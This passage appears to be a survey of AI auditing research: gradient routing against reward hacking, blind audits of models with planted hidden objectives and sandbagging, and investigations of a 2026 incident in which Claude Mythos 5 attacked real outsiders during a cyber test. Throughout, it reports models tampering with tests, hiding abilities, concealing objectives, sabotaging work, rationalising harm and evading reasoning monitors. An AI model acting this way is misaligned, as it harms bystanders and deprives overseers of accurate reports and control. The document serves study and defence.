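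Even with filtering, a model can learn from any cheating that the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show this with a simple task. A tiny language model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a small bonus for each unnecessary intensifier, such as "actually" or "indeed". The detector recognises three of the four rewarded words but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model ended up using "indeed". Across six such tasks, penalties and filtering each nearly eliminated the cheating that the detector could recognise but left high rates of the rest.

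### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Ward and colleagues instead propose letting the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a part of the network that developers later remove. This technique, *gradient routing*, first appeared in 2024, in experiments that included training a 273,000-parameter network with reinforcement learning in a small grid world. Anthropic has since worked on a version that isolates dangerous knowledge in removable modules, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but has not applied it to its production models.

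The new version, GRAFT, attaches two adapters to a language model, one to keep and one to discard. Let $M$ be 1 if the monitor flags a response as cheating and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g$ be the gradient for each adapter. The updates are then roughly

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{keep}} \propto (1 - M)\, g_{\text{keep}}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{discard}} \propto (1 + M)\, g_{\text{discard}}.$$

Training updates both adapters equally unless the monitor flags a response, in which case it updates only the second adapter, by twice as much. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

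Both adapters are active while the model attempts its main task, so the one that will be kept might not work properly alone. The researchers therefore also train it by itself on separate tasks, preferably ones where cheating is impossible.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It also supplied the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by tampering with the test. The monitor detected only one of the three known ways to cheat. After initial fine-tuning, the model cheated 4.7% of the time. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning.

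| Training method | Approximate rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Penalty for detected cheating | 26%, all undetected |
| Two adapters, but every response changes both | 22% |
| GRAFT, before removing the second adapter | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after removing it | Nearly zero |

A developer who used the penalty and relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model never cheated. The GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when cheating was impossible, so removing the adapter had not removed the puzzle-solving skill. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating in this setup but did not eliminate it, and those models solved fewer puzzles. In a variant where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

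Ward and colleagues then fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on records of other AI systems doing coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They tested the models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, cheating stayed below about 5% with most methods, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers did only one training run for each method. Also, a model that won't cheat even when a user asks it to may disobey users in other ways.

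It is unclear why removing the second adapter also removes cheating that the monitor never flagged. In the number puzzle, the model may not have explored other cheats much because the detectable one already earned high reward. That can't explain the result with Qwen3-32B, which learned from fixed records rather than by exploring. There, the second adapter may have learned enough about cheating in general that the first learned little from the undetected examples. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this limited.

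If the freight company's monitor detected false complaints but not tampering with deliveries, GRAFT would help with the tampering only if the agent learned both as forms of the same behaviour. Emergent misalignment suggests that this is possible, but a developer couldn't assume it for any particular pair of faults. GRAFT can also fail if the model comes to cheat on every attempt, because it then has no honest attempts to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the adapter that developers discard. The researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to produce undetected cheating, so their results don't show how common that problem is in real training.

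*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries to do without the monitor. It initialises one adapter with a steering vector for cheating, in the hope that whatever the model learns about cheating will go into that adapter without anyone labelling examples. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods that use labels suppressed nearly all of it.

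## Blind audits of models with a planted behaviour

The methods described so far need someone to name the fault first. The freight company can't build a probe for false complaints, or train its agent not to make them, unless it already suspects the agent of making them. A blind audit tests whether investigators can find a fault that nobody has described to them. A red team trains a model to have a hidden fault, then gives it to a blue team, which has to work out what is wrong with it. The red team then checks the answer.

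A probe can't replace this kind of search, because it detects only the fault it was built to detect. Even if the company built probes for 1,000 different faults, it would still miss any fault that wasn't on its list. And if each probe wrongly fired on 1% of models without its target fault, the company would get about 10 false alarms per model, along with any real one.

### The hidden-objectives audit

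Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit with four blue teams. The red team invented 52 errors and attributed them to reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers in training. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

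The finished model also exploited errors it had never practised exploiting. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the belief that reward models liked them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned to pursue high scores in general. At first it readily admitted this, so they also trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of the four also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the teams were told about one of the 52 behaviours. They had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

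The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked it, failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, where they could read the full list of errors or learn enough to ask the model what it knew about the subject. Because only one team lacked the data, the comparison can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. Real training data are also unlikely to include a neat set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

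On the fastest team, one researcher finished the audit in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that responded to text about reward-model errors.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well as the autoencoder, which had seemed to reveal information the model wouldn't disclose. The autoencoder was more useful when the investigation started from an odd behaviour. For example, searching for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. But the features that were active while the model wrote such a recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers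 switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

### Replacing the auditors with agents

Human auditors can do a given audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each attempt without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat an audit many times to measure how much a tool helps. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on three auditing agents.

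The first agent took the same test as the human teams, with tools for chatting with the model, searching the data and inspecting the model's internals. It succeeded in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

If the runs were independent and the combining agent always recognised a right answer, the success rate with $n$ runs would be

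$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n,$$

which is 43% for 4 runs and 75% for 10. The gain from running many agents was therefore smaller than it could have been, either because they tended to make the same mistakes or because the combining agent overlooked right answers. Even the 42% may be too high, because Anthropic also used this test while developing the agents.

The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. These tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the agents did much better when someone told them what to look for.

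### AuditBench: 56 models with a secret

Testing a tool on one planted behaviour can't show whether it works in general, so *AuditBench* (2026) covers 14, each planted in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for 56 models. Some behaviours show up in almost every conversation, such as flattering the user or trying to form an emotional bond. Others depend on the situation, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

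The four versions differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they trained the model to hide it. They planted it with either example conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. To discourage confessions, they trained some models on conversations with the confessions edited out. A stronger method also used those confessions as examples of what not to say.

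Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in their *AuditBench* blog post how often models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked adversarial questions. Before the models were trained not to confess, those that had learned the behaviour from documents confessed about 51% of the time, and those that had learned it from conversations about 9%. The stronger training method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

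The investigator is an AI agent that can always chat with the model and may also have one extra tool. It investigates each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of a run it submits up to ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. This standard is lenient, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses and every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. The success rates are therefore closer to detection rates than to overall accuracy, and they don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model without one.

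### Black-box tools did better

The black-box tools make the model produce text outside its usual role. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's messages instead of its own. In *text completion*, it continues text that isn't part of a conversation. The "scaffolded" versions of these tools have a second language model generate 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, so the investigator doesn't have to think of them.

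The white-box tools include steering, sparse autoencoders, the *logit lens* and *activation oracles*. The logit lens translates activations from an intermediate layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone and more than 50% of the time with the two best scaffolded tools. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures appear to predate a correction to some of the models, but the agent still did best with scaffolded black-box tools in the corrected results.

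This result is disappointing for interpretability. The training against confession targeted only what the models said, so tools that don't rely on their words should have had an advantage. The result is stronger evidence against the current tools than against interpretability as a whole, since other ways of reading a model's internals may work better.

White-box tools helped in some cases. In one, the planted behaviour was scepticism towards specific proposals to regulate AI. The table shows how often the agent found this behaviour in a model that had learned it from documents and had received only the weaker training against confessing.

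| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The autoencoder's features related to AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about those subjects until the bias appeared. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When the model had to write a user's messages, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

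### When a tool finds evidence but the agent doesn't use it

The researchers also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They ran each one on a fixed set of inputs and asked a judge, which knew the planted behaviour, whether the output was strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the judge knew the answer. If a tool reports that the freight agent's activations contain a lot about days of the week, that is strong evidence to someone who knows the agent sabotages rivals on Fridays, but an auditor who doesn't know this may take it for a normal concern with delivery dates. Similarly, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers. The auditing agent then asked general questions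 about puzzles and code, and never tested for that kind of cheating.

In other cases the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. An agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

A tool can also distract the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, this made the agent's success rate 11 percentage points lower than with chat alone. Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, lowered it by 5 points, because the agent relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

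### The effect of how researchers plant a behaviour

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the agent succeeded 22.2% of the time. On these harder models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

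A developer who tested a tool only on the easier models could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. Nobody knows which of the four versions is most like a real hidden fault, so *AuditBench* recommends testing tools on many kinds of model.

Some of the benchmark's models also had a conspicuous fault that the researchers hadn't planned. While checking 11,060 transcripts of the investigations, the researchers found that these models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. They traced this to a mistake in the training data for the stronger method, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of such responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

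### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that made each of these models describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which it had never been trained on, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

They also tried it on Anthropic's open copy of the hidden-objectives model, which was built from Llama. The model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never its objective of getting high scores. An auditor would have learned of some odd behaviours without learning the objective behind them, and might have corrected them one at a time.

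The adapter works best on faults that a model acquired after the version used to train the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, models described the fault in 22% and 26% of responses when they had acquired it later, but in 8% and 10% when the earlier version already had it. The adapter could therefore be less useful to a developer whose original model already has the fault.

### Models that hide their abilities

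In the audits described so far, the investigators knew that something was wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a blue team could also recognise sound models. Sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three were sound but could be given odd habits to mislead the investigators.

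In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three sound models as sandbaggers. The probes worked better than reading the transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger. But odd behaviour in the sound models also triggered the probes, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust the results.

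In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, though five models are too few to measure performance precisely. Coin flips would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. Developers may not need to know whether a model was sandbagging to measure what it can do, but they still need to know this to decide whether to trust it.

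After the game, the researchers tried other methods, including sparse autoencoders, but found no strong evidence that any of them would have changed the result. Shenoy and colleagues later applied a version of their adapter to the two sandbagging models. The models described some form of sandbagging in 33% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. The difference is a useful clue, but the models didn't describe the behaviour that the red team had planted.

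### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main objection to all of these audits is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a clearer trace than gradual training on many kinds of data. The same objection applies to the sleeper-agent probes.

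Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same harmless quirks in different ways. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often could be easier to find regardless of how it was planted.

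Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly to have it. The rate was 10.8% in a more realistic version, for which the researchers mixed the quirk into part of a model's original training, and 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it. In ordinary conversation, these models behaved much like the directly trained ones.

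The methods in that study mostly worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. The developer of a real system may not have a suitable earlier version. All the models were also small, at about a billion parameters, and the quirks were trivial. Diluting the training data with unrelated text, which should have made training more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

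The way a fault is planted can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that secretly followed a rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, the rules became easier to find with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens also tended to work better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

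Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still resembles the original in knowledge, conversation and reasoning. If it doesn't, researchers can blend the two sets of weights:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

A lower $q$ repairs more of the damage but weakens the planted behaviour.

The reply to the objection is that only planted faults come with a known right answer. If the freight company audits its real agent and finds nothing, the agent may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. How reassuring the result is depends on the audit's detection rate $d$, which the company can measure only on planted faults. If it starts with a probability $p$ that the agent has a hidden fault, and the audit never accuses a sound agent, the probability after a clean audit is

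$$\frac{p(1 - d)}{p(1 - d) + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that the model has a fault is 20% before the audit. A clean audit lowers $p$ to about 11% at the 51.3% success rate from the easier AuditBench models, but only to about 16% at the 22.2% rate from the harder ones. If real faults are even harder to find, a clean audit gives the company almost no evidence that the model is free of them.

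The objection therefore weakens the evidence from successful audits much more than the evidence from failed ones, because a tool that can't find an easy planted fault is unlikely to find a subtler natural one. The sandbagging audit is a partial exception, because its red team was trying to beat the auditors and may have made its models harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident. Comparisons between tools are also less reliable, since how researchers plant a fault can change which tool works best.

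### The planted behaviours closest to spite

None of the 14 AuditBench behaviours is spite. One model secretly favours Russia, and another gives Anthropic's researchers special treatment. Favouring one group can go together with hostility to its rivals, but neither model was trained to harm anyone at a cost to itself. A third model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, which loosely resembles excessive concern for honour.

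For a January 2026 audit at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to harm the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. To produce the training examples, they told a model that Anthropic had behaved dangerously and unethically, and that the model should therefore sabotage even the company's harmless work. They removed these instructions before training, but also trained one of the three models on documents describing the grievance.

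A human auditor received the three saboteurs and two benign models, along with about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated testing agent. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent flagged only one saboteur. It usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summaries and average scores obscured this evidence. For example, if 21 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.08.

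This test was easy in some respects, because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage, and they sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic. It also doesn't show that auditors could recognise spite, because the instructions presented sabotage as the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so harming the company was meant to be a means to that end.

An investigator auditing a model for vengefulness would probably have to stage a betrayal, and an agent that only chatted with the model would be unlikely to think of that. The red team should also provide a model that retaliates only as a deterrent, because otherwise the blue team could succeed just by noticing retaliation.

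## Investigations of misbehaviour in real systems

When a model misbehaves outside a planned experiment, investigators have no red team to tell them the correct explanation. One of the most closely studied cases is a July 2026 incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which both AISI and the model's developer investigated.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI agents could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network AISI had built. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software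 project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The models' results are only roughly comparable because the runs didn't all use the same tasks and instructions.

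The test was partly to blame, because some of its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route to the data, so an agent could hardly succeed within the rules. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Both assessments can be right, because a better test would have kept the model away from real people without changing what it was willing to do to them.

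Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed that, the incident was largely a factual mistake. In August, AISI did not yet know how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Replaying the incident with different information

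A real incident has no control group, so investigators have to create one by rerunning the incident with something changed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step, changed the information in it, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model invented the outside world's responses. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 questions about the maintainer instead.

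They first removed wording that misdescribed the maintainer as a "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope and that an attack would affect real people. With about four of these in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing.)

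Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack made a large difference, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The edited summaries still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so Mythos 5 may have been following its own plan without taking into account who the maintainer was. Such carelessness would still be a serious fault in an agent that works unsupervised. This explanation also wouldn't account for why Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued the attack from the same summaries.

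Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the others.

The gap between a model's answers and its actions is a problem for any method that relies on asking the model about its conduct. The freight agent could answer every question about sabotage correctly and still sabotage a rival halfway through a long auction. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

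### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one too. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, but this assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack.

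All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. AISI therefore calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks the motive was probably to complete the task, which would make the harm a means to that end rather than an act of spite.

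The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. But AISI also found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. An AI judge reviewed what the model had learned in 25 of these runs and found evidence of a link between the maintainer and the exercise in only one.

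Anthropic had already found a similar bias in other incidents. In September, it published an assessment of four cases, one involving Mythos 5, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been given fictional tasks and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during that incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions, treated the results as part of a simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in the other 27%. Among the actions that did address the question, it clearly recognised the evidence in less than 2%.

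Soon after Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers to questions, but this fell close to zero much later in the task. Over the whole incident, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. This suggests that its stated confidence depended partly on its audience.

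### Did the stated belief affect what the model did?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of its own incident with added clues. Just before the model committed to its plan, the clues raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of runs with or without the clues.

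A plain statement that the model was on the public internet worked much better. After reading it, Mythos 5 never continued along the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model could respond to the fact that its target was real, but only when that fact was stated outright.

The timing of a message also mattered. The model stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction. XenoSpectrum summarises a similar pattern in the AISI incident, where recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

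These results changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said. Both organisations concluded that Mythos 5's statements about a simulation were not a reasonable reading of the evidence and don't adequately explain what it did, but neither has shown that it knew the truth and lied.

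### Looking inside the model

AISI's conclusions rest on the model's conduct, its written reasoning and its answers. Anthropic could also examine activations, and in its September assessment it used a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model, $V$, writes a description of the activations $a$, and a second copy, $R$, tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone:

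$$t = V(a), \qquad \hat{a} = R(t)$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{a}$ is close to $a$, so the text $t$ has to carry information about the activations. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and they sometimes contain fabricated details.

Anthropic examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. A good control would be a run in an environment that really was simulated. If the same signal appeared in 19% of those actions too, it would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

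A second tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before a particular word. It found this resemblance for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The difference is small, and the measure can't show what the model was uncertain about.

The researchers also searched Mythos 5's reassuring answers for signs of rationalisation and found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 (4%). Some of the descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

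The same search on another model gave only weak evidence. When asked whether it would proceed against a real target, an internal research model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued its task anyway. The tool found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was just the remaining 15 answers, a sign that appeared at the same 5% rate would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

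Anthropic concludes only that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its internal representations. The replays are stronger evidence because they changed one thing at a time and measured the effect.

### Why did newer models do better?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the July incident was a fluke. In each one, a model had a cybersecurity task and could attack an unrelated outsider. Anthropic had separately built a simulation of its Mythos 5 incident. The table compares the three models that have published results from both simulations.

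| Model | Attempted the final step of an attack (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

The two organisations agree that the newer models behave better, but they disagree about how much of this to credit to training. Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the exercises hadn't covered. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

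Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and is otherwise as likely to attack as Mythos 5. It would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to bring the attack rate from 60% down to 0.3%. That would be remarkably consistent, so better alignment probably accounts for some of the change. But the model can recognise a test without saying so, so AISI can't rule out that test recognition alone explains the drop by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested.

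Recognising a simulation can also distort the results in the other direction, because a model that correctly works out that nobody real is involved may attack when it otherwise wouldn't. GPT-6 Astra attempted the final step in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how worrying the 30% figure is.

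AISI still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. The attacks broke the rules of the task in any case, and models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. OpenAI detected such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the models were doing real work.

When they held back, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step, but its stated reasons suggest that this may have been due more to difficulty than to restraint. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted it at rates of 7% and 32%.

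The investigators also differ on where the fault came from. AISI suspects that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish the task. Anthropic searched its training records for this and found examples of biased reasoning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against a direct incentive. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

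### Interpretability before release

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's cards now include evidence from the models' internals. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive.

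The tools had therefore detected something relevant to the July incident before it happened. But the card's overall assessment was that Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8. In AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of space before finishing. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Interpretability can only examine the states a test puts the model into, so it didn't make up for the missing test.

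Audits reported in system cards also use model internals to deal with evaluation awareness. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their findings with other methods.

Researchers who find hidden awareness can then test whether it changes the model's behaviour. They find a direction in the activations that corresponds to recognising a test, suppress it by steering, and rerun the test. Suppose the freight agent sabotages rivals in 1% of staged auctions. If the rate rises to 6% when the company suppresses this direction, but stays near 1% when it suppresses a random direction of the same size, the agent was probably behaving well in part because it recognised the test.

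In an experiment described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), suppressing directions linked to test recognition made some forms of misbehaviour moderately more common. Such a rise is fairly informative if the controls don't show it too. No change is harder to interpret, because the directions may capture only part of how the model recognises tests. The same method could help settle the dispute about newer models. If suppressing the relevant directions in Mythos 5.1 brought its attack rate much closer to that of Mythos 5, test recognition would explain much of the improvement.

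Evidence from a model's internals matters more as its written reasoning becomes less reliable. When Anthropic ran a monitor that reads written reasoning on its three main incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read the model's reasoning.

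### What a single case can establish

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model broke into outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome may have been lucky, and someone who read only that transcript could wrongly conclude that the model would reliably stop once it noticed a real victim.

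In the replays, the researchers also found a possible remedy that they could not have found from the transcript alone. The target assigned to the model had gone offline, and the model had no way to abandon the task. When the researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its target. Some reckless behaviour may therefore depend on the agent having no acceptable way to fail.

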